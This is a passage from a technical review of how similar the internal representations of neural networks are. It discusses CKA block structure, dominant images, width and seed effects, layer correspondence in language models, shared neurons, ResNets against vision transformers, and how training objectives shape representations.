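The layers in a block still apply nonlinear operations, but they contribute little to the classification. When simple classifiers were trained on successive layers, their accuracy rose steadily in networks without block structure but hardly at all inside a block. Nguyen and colleagues also deleted residual blocks one by one, starting from the end of each stage and leaving the bypass connections in place. Deleting residual blocks from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with block structure, but lowered it more in networks without that structure.

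### Differences between seeds and between shapes

In small ResNets, the heatmap comparing the layers of two networks trained from different seeds looked much like the heatmap comparing a single network's layers with each other. In large ResNets, layers outside the block structure showed some similarity across seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Wide and deep networks without block structure had similar representations at the same relative depth.

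This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that wide networks agree more across seeds. The difference in measures can explain part of the conflict, since PWCCA gives a dominant component less weight than CKA does. It cannot explain the results of Kornblith and colleagues, who also used linear CKA. Their eight-layer networks may have been too shallow to form a block, although neither study checked this. Width therefore increases agreement in some networks but not all, and a wide network trained on too little data can score very low against the same network trained from another seed.

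Wide and deep networks also make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 ResNets with 62 layers and 100 with 14 layers and twice the width. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they differed in which images they got wrong, much more than two groups of the same architecture did.

On ImageNet, networks with extra width in the third stage and networks with extra depth there differed significantly in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes, where chance alone would produce about 50. The differences were small. Wide networks scored 74.9% on structures and geological formations, against 74.6% for deep ones, while deep networks scored 72.4% on consumer goods, against 72.1% for wide ones. Both scored 81.6% on dogs. Differences between classes accounted for only 11% of the variation between individual images, so most of the disagreement was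 over particular images rather than whole classes.

### A few dominant images

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, asked why the first component was so strong within a network and differed so much between seeds. When they projected each test image onto this component, most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images also produced unusually large activations throughout the block.

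The dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another copy with a different seed. Plain blue images activated the first network more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect. The pattern was reversed in the second network. Each block therefore reflected a real and simple property of the data, but the seed influenced which property.

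Removing the most dominant 10% of images before computing CKA, without changing the networks, eliminated the block structure in all three training runs tested. In one run, removing 1% was enough.

A bright square in a CKA heatmap may therefore reflect how a network treats a small minority of its inputs. Similarly, a low score between two networks trained from different seeds may mean only that they have different dominant images, even if they represent the rest in similar ways. To test for either problem, one can check how much variance the first component explains and recompute the scores without the inputs that dominate it. Changing the kernel helps only partly. Linear CKA gave the strongest blocks, but the other kernels that Nguyen and colleagues tried were also sensitive to the dominant images. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap should be less vulnerable because it gives every input's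 neighbourhood equal weight, however large that input's activations are.

A heatmap can also stabilize while the representations are still changing. In a 110-layer ResNet trained for 300 epochs, the heatmap changed little after epoch 20, but the representations inside the block and the images that dominated them kept changing long after that, especially during the first half of training.

Networks can perform well without block structure. Nguyen and colleagues eliminated it without reducing accuracy by penalising any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of the layer's variance. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the block structure, as did pretraining on other data. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network, removed it at every size they examined. The penalty, pretraining and Shake-Shake also made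 networks trained from different seeds more alike, which suggests that the low similarity scores between large networks come from the training procedure as well as from size. These experiments all used fairly small image datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the same happens in large language models.

### Why very wide networks might agree

Averaging over many units gives one reason to expect agreement between wide networks. Write $a_i(x)$ for the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$ in a layer of width $N$. The average product of the activations for two inputs is

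$$K(x,x')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i(x)\,a_i(x')$$

Suppose each unit behaves like an independent draw from one distribution that does not depend on the seed. As the width $N$ grows, the product of a unit's activations on two inputs, averaged over all units, approaches a fixed value. The random differences shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the width would halve them. Linear CKA compares tables of these averaged products, after centring, so two very wide networks would score close to 1 even if no unit in one had an exact counterpart in the other.

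The argument requires a theory of what training does to very wide networks. Morcos and colleagues pointed to an infinite-width limit in which networks are equivalent to Gaussian processes, a standard kind of random function. But in the usual infinite-width limits, the hidden layers don't adapt to the data, so these limits can't explain why networks that learn their features end up with similar representations. Under the maximal update parameterization (μP), a different way of scaling the network with width, the hidden layers keep learning however wide they become.

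*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) tests whether ordinary networks come close to this second limit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained μP networks of many widths, mostly without repeating data, and used the widest as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, ResNets with about 128 channels behaved almost like much wider ones for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, this took about 512 channels and held for four passes with heavily altered images. Transformers trained on one pass of Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, needed a width of about 4,000, compared with GPT-3's width of 12,288.

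Besides having similar losses, sufficiently wide networks gave similar outputs on individual test examples throughout training. The similarity tables of their hidden layers also approached those of the widest network, as did the attention patterns in transformers.

On harder tasks, narrow networks followed wide ones early in training and then fell behind, and the wider the network, the later this happened. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. The first is random initialization, which makes networks of the same width differ. Averaging the outputs of many copies removes this effect, but an average of many narrow networks still performed worse than one wide network. They call this second cause the bias of narrower width. This bias is consistent with the CKA scores, where narrow networks resembled each other more than they resembled the widest one.

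Consistency across widths can fail when training repeats a limited dataset many times. On a subset of 200,000 images, single networks' training performance did not converge as width increased, though their test performance did. Block structure also appears when networks are large relative to their data. Both findings suggest that wide networks agree best when data is plentiful. The repeated-data experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured performance and not representations.

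Parameterization also matters, since Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency across widths under the alternative scalings they tested. This makes the older width experiments harder to interpret, because changing the width without rescaling the learning rate may also change how a network learns. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 copies of one architecture at various learning rates, the copies fell into five clusters that corresponded to the rates.

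### Corresponding depths in language models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 openly available transformer language models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They fed each model 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and recorded the last token's activations at the end of every layer. For each pair of layers from two models, they computed mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=10$, using the angle between activations as the distance. Unrelated representations would share about 0.5% of neighbours.

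In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours of a text about ice climbing. Many of those neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours were different, and six of them matched those at layer 40 of the Gemma model. The nearest neighbours therefore changed with depth in much the same way in both models.

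Wolfram and Schein arranged the scores for each pair of models in a table, with one model's layers along each side. In every table, the highest scores ran along the diagonal. They tested this by comparing the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. An ordinary t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it wrongly treats neighbouring cells as independent. A stricter test that preserved these local dependencies gave p-values of at most about 0.005.

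Relative depth is only an approximate guide to which layers match. When Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, was compared with Mistral-7B, which has 32, their early layers matched almost one to one, but a long run of middle layers in the larger model matched a much shorter run in the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs roughly the same number of layers to parse its input, and that small models do the more abstract processing that follows in fewer layers. Most of the extra layers in larger models may therefore be in the middle.

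The match also depends on the input. It was clear on web text, including film reviews, but weak when one model was given English passages and the other their German translations. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers differed much more on prompts that contained instructions.

Layers at similar relative depths match both in convolutional networks compared with CKA and in language models compared by the nearest neighbours of their representations, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of one measure. But the language models differed in size, training data and design at once, so their results show that layers can match despite these differences but do not isolate the effect of width or depth.

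### Shared neurons in larger models

Two networks can have similar layers even if their individual neurons do not match. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for "Rosetta Neurons", pairs of neurons in two models that are each other's best match. They ran the same inputs through both models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other, considering only neurons in the transformers' feed-forward layers.

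For language, they matched models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families on about 10 million tokens. The models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For vision, they matched image generators with models that recognise images, up to about 5 billion parameters. In both cases, the number of shared neurons $R$ followed a power law in the total number of neurons $N$:

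$$R \approx cN^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction that is shared falls by 60%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend with size, so a larger pool of candidates probably does not explain the growth in shared neurons.

"Divergent selectivity" in the title means that the difference between two groups of neurons in the same model grows with model size. In larger models, the shared neurons responded to narrower and more coherent sets of inputs, while the others remained unselective. Dravid and colleagues measured this in language models by checking whether a neuron's output favoured a small set of words. In vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the images that most activated a neuron had a single feature in common. The shared neurons in larger Pythia models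 also responded more often to code and mathematics, although all the Pythia models had the same training data.

Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. Only sufficiently important features are worth representing cleanly in a single neuron, and the rest are mixed together in ways that differ from model to model. Suppose that the importance of the $r$-th most important feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and that the total capacity for isolating features grows in proportion to $N$. The number of cleanly represented features then grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The observed exponents would correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Growth slower than $N$ does not independently confirm the explanation, because it follows from the assumption that $\beta>1$. The predicted increase in the selectivity of the shared neurons is a better test, and the measurements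 are consistent with this prediction.

Larger models could represent their inputs as similarly as smaller ones do even if a smaller share of their neurons match, because two models can mix the same features differently across their neurons and still place the same inputs close together. The neuron counts and neighbour overlaps come from different models and texts, so it is unclear whether agreement between whole layers rises, falls or stays level as the share of matched neurons shrinks.

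## Convolutional networks against vision transformers

Replacing convolution with self-attention changes how information moves across the image, whereas changing a ResNet's width or depth leaves its basic operation the same. Comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers is therefore a harder test of whether separately trained networks learn similar representations.

### How each layer combines information

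The filters of a convolutional layer cover only a small window around each position, often three positions by three. Write $x_p$ for the activations at position $p$ and $W_d$ for the weights at offset $d$ within the window $D$. Before the nonlinearity, the output is

$$y_p=\sum_{d\in D}W_d\,x_{p+d}$$

In a convolutional network, distant parts of the image can affect the same activation only after many layers. For example, ten layers of 3 by 3 filters that move one position at a time cover a window of 21 by 21 positions. Most convolutional networks also reduce the resolution at a few points, which widens the window in jumps. This suggests that early layers will represent edges and textures and later layers will represent whole objects, with clear breaks where the resolution changes.

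A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a token. It usually adds one more, the CLS token, from which it reads the class. In a self-attention layer, each token receives a weighted average over all tokens:

$$y_p=\sum_q a_{pq}\,Vx_q,\qquad a_{pq}=\frac{\exp\!\big(Qx_p\cdot Kx_q/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_r\exp\!\big(Qx_p\cdot Kx_r/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

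Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the vector $Qx_p$. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel. The weights $a_{pq}$ depend on the content of the image, and even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners. The number of tokens stays the same from layer to layer. One would therefore expect the early layers to contain global information and the representation to change more evenly through the layers. Nothing forces a head to attend to nearby patches, so any preference for them has to come from training.

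### Similarity within and between the two designs

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared two ResNets with four ViTs. One ResNet had 50 layers at standard width, and the other had 152 at double width. The ViTs were ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, where the letter stands for base, large or huge and the number is the patch width in pixels. Most of the models were trained to classify images from JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million labelled images, and some were trained on ImageNet alone. The researchers measured similarity with linear CKA, averaged over 20 samples of 10,240 images. They counted intermediate steps such as normalisation as layers, so their layer counts are higher than the models' names suggest.

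The ResNets' heatmaps showed distinct stages, with little similarity between lower and higher layers. The ViTs' heatmaps showed a fairly uniform grid, and their lower and higher layers were much more similar. A few dominant images could account for some of this uniformity, as they did for the block structure in large ResNets.

The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled about the lowest quarter of the ViT's. The upper half resembled about the next third, and the ViT's final third was less similar to every ResNet layer. These fractions are approximate and do not quite add up to a whole network. The lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 matched about 25 layers of ViT-B/32, and the lowest 100 layers of the larger ResNet matched about 30 layers of ViT-H/14.

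Layers in the two designs correspond in the same order, but not at the same relative depth. A layer halfway up a ResNet corresponds to one about a quarter of the way up a ViT. *Contravariance Theory* treats this difference as a complication of the usual hierarchy rather than an exception to it. In that hierarchy, early layers match early layers and late layers match late ones.

To look for the cause, Raghu and colleagues measured how far each attention head reaches. They took the distance in pixels between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted it by the attention weights, and averaged over 5,000 images. In ViTs trained on JFT-300M, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, while the highest layers had only global heads.

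Raghu and colleagues then compared subsets of heads from the ViT's first block, ranging from the most local to the most global, with the lower layers of a ResNet. CKA similarity fell steadily as the heads' average attention distance grew. The local heads, unlike the global ones, had learned features close to those of early convolutions. They call this an interventional test, but it only selects heads from a trained model and does not change the training.

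They also used gradients to find the region of pixels that affects a unit in practice. In the ResNets this region grew gradually with depth. In the ViTs it was larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network.

### Skip connections

Both designs have residual (skip) connections, which add a block's input $z$ to what the block computes from it, $f(z)$. A high ratio $\lVert z\rVert/\lVert f(z)\rVert$ means that the block changes the representation little. The ratio was much higher throughout the ViT than in the 50-layer ResNet. In the first half of the ViT, the CLS token passed through mostly unchanged while the patch tokens changed substantially, and in the second half the pattern reversed.

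Raghu and colleagues tested whether skip connections cause the uniform structure by training ViTs without them in one block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the connections from a middle block also reduced performance by 4%.

This is the study's best causal evidence because it changes the network itself. It shows that the ViT's uniformity depends on its skip connections. But ResNets also have skip connections and still divide into stages, so skip connections alone cannot make a network uniform. One likely reason is that a ResNet changes its resolution and number of channels between stages, where its skip connections cannot pass the input on unchanged.

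Attention may not be essential to the ViT's structure either. MLP-Mixer also splits the image into patches but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. In preliminary tests it resembled a ViT more than a ResNet, although its heatmaps showed a small early block and a larger later one.

### Keeping track of position

Object detection requires a network to preserve information about where objects are. Raghu and colleagues tested whether ViTs and ResNets do this by computing CKA between a single token in the final block and each patch of the input image. For a ResNet, they treated all the channels at one position as a token. In a ViT, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, and tokens from the edge were similar to edge patches in general. ResNet tokens showed much weaker localisation.

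However, the ResNet averages over all positions before it classifies, while the standard ViT uses the CLS token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with averaging instead, its localisation became much weaker as well. Much of the apparent difference in localisation between convolution and attention therefore comes from the last step of the network.

Simple classifiers trained on single tokens, with ten labelled images per ImageNet class, confirmed this. In the higher layers, classifiers using a token from the ResNet or the averaging ViT classified the whole image well, but those using a patch token from the standard ViT did poorly. The standard ViT's patch tokens can keep information about their own locations because the CLS token gathers the information used to classify the image.

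### What more data changes

The ResNets and ViTs trained on JFT-300M had the same images and labels, so data cannot explain the differences in their stage structure, how their layers match up, and how early they have access to global information. But large ViTs apparently need a lot of data to learn the locality that convolution builds in. When trained only on ImageNet, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not learn to attend locally in their lowest layers, and they performed much worse. ViT-B/32 learned local heads on either dataset and performed about equally well on both.

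The amount of data also affects some layers more than others. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs on subsets of JFT-300M and compared each with the same architecture trained on the full set. With 3% of the images, about nine million, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the fully trained model. The higher layers needed much more data to reach similar representations, especially in ViT-L/16.

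Classifiers trained on the middle layers of the larger ViTs were about 30 percentage points more accurate when the ViTs had been pretrained on JFT-300M rather than on ImageNet alone. By this test, the larger ViTs also had better intermediate representations than the ResNets when all models were pretrained on JFT-300M. Fine-tuning pretrained ViTs on other tasks, including medical and satellite images, hardly changed the first four or five layers. The results of comparing a ResNet with a ViT can therefore depend on how much data the ViT has seen, most of all in the upper layers.

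### Small datasets

In *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*, Zhu, Chen and Yang (2023) repeated the comparison with far less data. They trained a six-layer ViT (9.6 million parameters) and an 18-layer ResNet (11.5 million) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. Both networks trained for 500 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

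| Dataset | ViT accuracy (%) | ResNet accuracy (%) | Layer match between ViT and ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.36 | 92.8 | the pattern from JFT-300M disappears |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.31 | 70.7 | the pattern from JFT-300M disappears |
| SVHN | 95.17 | 95.78 | a similar pattern, but each part of the ResNet matches more of the ViT |

On SVHN, the lower layers of the two networks still matched. The ResNet's higher layers matched the ViT's middle-to-higher layers, and the ViT's highest layers resembled nothing in the ResNet. The ViT needed more of its layers than before to reach representations like the ResNet's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that digits, unlike CIFAR photographs, are simple enough for a ViT to learn local relations from. SVHN also has about 600,000 images, compared with 60,000 in each CIFAR dataset, so the amount of data may have contributed if the training used all of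 SVHN.

The results agree with the finding that early local attention depends on data, but they are weak evidence for it. Zhu and colleagues compared their heatmaps by eye with those of much larger models trained on JFT-300M, so the models differed in size as well as training data. Using one learning rate for both networks may also have favoured the ResNet. The disappearance of the layer match does not explain why the ViT performed badly, since poor training could cause both the disappearance and the bad performance.

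### Modern convolutional networks

ResNets and ViTs differ in more than convolution and attention. To identify the other differences that confound comparisons, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) started from a ResNet with an improved training procedure and redesigned it step by step to resemble a hierarchical vision transformer, producing a purely convolutional network called ConvNeXt. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) lists the main changes, which include 7×7 windows, the smoother activation function common in transformers, layer normalisation and a first layer that cuts the image into patches.

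Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, used ConvNeXt to match the ViT more closely. Their supervised ConvNeXt and ViT had 89 and 87 million parameters, were trained on the same two versions of ImageNet, and both reached 85.5% accuracy. A second pair was trained the way CLIP is, on the same 400 million captioned images, and scored 66.3% and 67.0% on ImageNet without further training on it.

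Within each pair, the two designs made similar kinds of mistakes. On ImageNet-X, which labels images by 16 factors such as pose, lighting and occlusion, the supervised models differed noticeably on only two factors and the CLIP models on three. However, the ViTs relied more on shape than the convolutional networks did when images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, although this gap was much smaller in the CLIP pair.

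Earlier work had found that ViTs were better calibrated than convolutional networks: their confidence was closer to their accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues found that a supervised ConvNeXt was better calibrated than a supervised ViT, and attributed the earlier result to older networks such as ResNets. Some differences once attributed to convolution may therefore come from the older designs of the networks tested. The study compared the models' behaviour and not their layers, so it does not show whether ConvNeXt's representations are closer to a ViT's than a ResNet's are.

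Comparisons with the brain also show a small effect of architecture. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues found that convolutional networks and ViTs with matched training correspond about equally well to brain scans of the human visual system, and that the training objective and images mattered more. But the study used only the best-matching layer of each model for each brain region, so it would miss any differences in how the earlier layers lead up to that layer.

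### How representations change from layer to layer

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, examined that progression directly. Their four main models were a ViT and a ConvNeXt trained to classify, DINOv2 (a ViT trained without labels) and iGPT (a transformer trained to predict the next pixel). They used 10,000 images and a measure called information imbalance. For each image, it takes the nearest neighbour in representation $A$ and finds that neighbour's rank in representation $B$, where rank 1 is the closest:

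$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A=1\big\rangle$$

A score near 0 means that an image's nearest neighbour in $A$ is also close to it in $B$, and unrelated representations score about 1. With 10,000 images, a score of 0.2 means that the nearest neighbour in $A$ ranks about 1,000th in $B$ on average. The score from $A$ to $B$ can differ from the score from $B$ to $A$, which shows whether one representation predicts the other better than it is predicted by it.

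In the ViT and DINOv2, the score rose smoothly with the distance between layers, but in ConvNeXt it changed irregularly. The score between ConvNeXt's middle layer and layer 5 was about 0.2, then rose to 0.3 at layer 6 and fell below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of the changes in score between neighbouring layers was at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt and below 0.05 in the other models. Using more images did not remove the difference.

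Class information also fluctuated across layers. Mahaut and Baroni trained a separate simple classifier for each ImageNet class at every layer. In an extreme case, the ConvNeXt classifier for pizza reached 100% accuracy early, dropped to 50% for several layers and then repeatedly recovered. Different classes peaked at different layers.

They suggest that convolution's restriction to local combinations causes the irregularity, but their additional models complicate this explanation. A ConvNeXt trained with the DINOv3 objective and a ConvNeXt V2 trained to fill in hidden parts of images were both markedly smoother than the classifier, though still less smooth than the transformers. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) explains that the DINOv3 ConvNeXts were trained to imitate a ViT with seven billion parameters, so they may have acquired some of its smoothness.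 ConvNeXt V2 has an extra normalisation step, which may also have affected the result. Architecture probably contributes to the irregularity, but training clearly changes how large it is.

*Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) used CKA to compare each layer of a ViT and a ResNet with a representation of which objects tend to occur together. Similarity rose with depth in both, but the ViT reached a high level by layers 6 to 8, while the ResNet reached a comparable level only in deeper layers.

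Mahaut and Baroni also examined what kind of information determines which images are neighbours. They grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and roughness of texture, then measured the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to at least one of the same groups. This share would be 15.2% if images were placed at random. In early layers it was above 48% for all four models. It fell substantially in the later layers of both classifiers, the ViT and ConvNeXt, but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT.

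A transformer and a convolutional network both lost the low-level information, while two other transformers kept it, so the difference does not match the split between convolution and attention. The training objective is a plausible cause, because a classifier can discard colour and texture once it has identified the object. But the two models that kept the information also had more than a billion parameters each, compared with about 300 to 350 million for the classifiers, so size could have contributed.

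### Do the last layers agree more?

Two networks can arrive at the same representation through different intermediate steps. Mahaut and Baroni give the example of sorting objects by shape and colour, where one network might separate the shapes first and another the colours, but both would end with the same groups. The final representations of a ResNet and a ViT therefore need not differ just because a ResNet is divided into stages and a ViT has uniform layers.

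Accurate classifiers must agree on some predictions. If two classifiers are each right on 85.5% of the same images, both must be right on at least 71% of them. But a prediction depends only on which class has the highest score, so the layer before the output can still arrange the images in many ways.

Under CKA, the last layers of different architectures usually agree less than the early ones. In the 2021 study, the final third of the ViTs' layers had no close counterpart in the ResNets. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *One-for-All*, found that MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, resembled only the shallower layers of a ViT. *Distilling Knowledge from Heterogeneous Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same for networks that label every pixel of an image. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) compared VMamba, a state-space model for images, with MambaOut, a related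 network without the state-space component. Their early stages were similar, but VMamba's final stage differed from MambaOut's and from its own earlier stages.

Part of the gap may come from the CLS token. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the final third of the ViT does not resemble any ResNet layer because it mainly processes this token. A fairer test would compare the CLS token with the ResNet's average over positions, or use a ViT that also averages. The CLS token cannot explain the results for VMamba and MambaOut if both average over positions, as their standard versions do.

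In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Hao and colleagues worked around the mismatch between architectures by attaching extra classifiers to the student's intermediate layers and training them to match the teacher's class scores, which contain less information specific to the architecture. This improved students by up to 8.0% on CIFAR-100 and 0.7% on ImageNet. *Heterogeneous Asymmetric Contrastive Distillation* (2026) found that class scores still differ between architectures, with a transformer teacher concentrating its probability on fewer classes than a convolutional one, even after the scale of the scores was standardised.

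The last layers look more similar when compared by nearest neighbours, at least in one example. For a photograph of a dog, Mahaut and Baroni found that the late layers of ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2 shared two of their three closest neighbours out of 100,000 images. Their averages show less agreement. Information imbalance between ConvNeXt and the late layers of DINOv2 was around 0.5 in both directions, which means that an image's nearest neighbour in one model ranked, on average, about 2,500th out of 10,000 in the other. A few badly misplaced neighbours can raise that average a lot, which may explain why the models agree so much more in the example.

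In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the final representations of eight image encoders, using a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours. The encoders trained to recognise or describe image content agreed substantially despite their different architectures and objectives. Untrained copies scored below 0.01, so the agreement came from learning. The researchers did not compare earlier layers, so their results cannot show whether the encoders agreed more in their final representations than in earlier ones.

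Even the final representations retain a clear trace of the architecture. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared the second-to-last layers of 35 models trained on ImageNet. They sorted the models into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels, and asked how far similarity within a family exceeded similarity between families:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\big)}}$$

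Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores. The average $d'$ was 3.95 with RSA, 3.03 with Procrustes alignment and 2.02 when any linear map was allowed. The families are therefore easiest to tell apart by the pattern of distances between images, and a flexible linear map removes part of the difference. $d'$ can be high even when the families differ only slightly, because a small gap between mean scores is enough if the scores vary little.

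The way Wu and colleagues represented the ViTs may also have widened the gap. They averaged the patch tokens and left out the CLS token, although standard ViTs classify from the CLS token and their patch tokens stay tied to particular locations. Architecture does not explain all of the separation, since RSA also distinguished supervised from self-supervised models of the same design. *Teaching Matters* (2022) similarly found that ViTs' last-layer CLS tokens were usually more alike when the models had similar kinds of supervision.

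## Supervised, self-supervised and language-supervised training

Mahaut and Baroni's two classifiers lost information about colour and texture in their late layers, while two models trained without labels kept it. The training objective could explain this, because it determines which differences between inputs a network must represent to lower its loss. For example, the common objectives treat a photograph of a brown dog running left along a beach differently.

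### What each objective rewards

In supervised training, the last layer turns an image's representation into a score $z_k$ for each class $k$. If the correct class is $c$, the usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k\exp(z_k)}$$

The loss falls as the score for the correct class rises above the others, so the network has to keep information that separates dogs from the other classes. Recording which way the dog is running does not lower the loss. The network may still keep information about the sand, because a beach makes some classes more likely than others.

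Contrastive learning is self-supervised. It makes two randomly altered versions, or views, of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, in a batch of $N$ images, the method SimCLR minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(v_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

where $v$ is the network's output for a view, sim is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The network has to discard whatever the alterations change, such as the exact colours and the dog's position in the frame. It also has to keep something that distinguishes this photograph from all the others in the batch, including those of other dogs.

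Masked-image reconstruction, also self-supervised, hides some patches of the image and trains the network to restore them. A common version measures the error in the pixels of the hidden patches $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\lVert x_p-\hat{x}_p\rVert^2$$

Training a network to predict nearby pixels rewards it for keeping anything that helps with the prediction. In a photograph of a dog on sand, this includes the texture of the sand, the colour of the dog's coat and the exact position of its legs. The objective does not directly reward the network for giving two photographs of dogs similar representations.

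Language-supervised models such as CLIP train an image encoder and a text encoder together. Write $u_i$ for the output for image $i$ and $w_i$ for the output for its caption. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}=-\frac12\left[\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(u_i,w_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\text{sim}(u_i,w_j)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(u_i,w_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\text{sim}(u_j,w_i)/\tau)}\right]$$

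Contrastive language supervision trains a network to match each image with its caption and each caption with its image, so the network learns to represent what people tend to mention in captions. If the caption is "A dog running on the beach", representing the animal, the action and the setting helps the network make the match, but representing which way the dog is running does not.

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, tested how much visual detail caption matching discards. They compared SigLIP, which learns only by matching images with captions, with SigLIP2, which also learns from captioning, masked prediction and self-distillation. They froze each encoder and trained a second network on 115,000 photographs to rebuild the image from the encoder's last layer. The images rebuilt from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at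 all four resolutions tested, whether similarity was measured with CLIP's embeddings or SigLIP2's own. The extra objectives probably explain this, but SigLIP2 was also trained on multilingual captions, while SigLIP was trained on English ones.

### Different losses in the same ResNet

A loss acts on a network's output, and earlier layers can keep information that the output does not need. Two objectives may therefore produce different final layers but similar earlier ones. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* by training separate 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with labels and with SimCLR, using three seeds for each method. They compared the networks' representations of the 10,000 test images using linear CKA at two points in each of the 16 residual blocks, just before and just after the block's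 input is added back.

Corresponding layers of the two kinds of network were highly similar through most of the network when compared after the residual addition, but only in the earliest blocks when compared before it. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two objectives lead to similar intermediate representations by different steps. However, residual connections carry earlier representations forward, so later layers can remain similar even when the blocks in between compute different things.

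In the last three blocks, the representations diverged quickly. To find out why, Grigg and colleagues altered the test images in two random ways and used CKA to compare the two sets of representations within each network. The SimCLR network became less sensitive to the alterations with depth, most of all in its last few layers. The supervised network, although tested with weaker alterations, became more sensitive until its last group of blocks, where the trend reversed slightly. They also computed CKA between each layer and the class labels, which rose with depth in both networks but much faster in the final blocks of the supervised one.

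Each network's final layers had therefore fitted its own objective. SimCLR also learned much of the class structure without labels, since simple classifiers trained on its layers became steadily more accurate with depth. The comparison did not completely isolate the effect of the loss, because the SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 epochs and the supervised ones for 300, and the two used different image augmentations.

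In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) kept the labels the same and varied only the supervised loss. They trained eight 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet with each of nine losses. Some of the losses replace softmax cross-entropy, and others add a penalty or random noise to it. CKA between networks trained with different losses was high through most of the network, and consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th of the 16 blocks. In those last blocks, two networks trained with softmax cross-entropy from different seeds were much more similar to each other than either was to a network trained with another loss, so seed differences alone don't explain the gap.

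The losses differed mainly in how tightly they grouped images of the same class in the layer before the output. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues measured this as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

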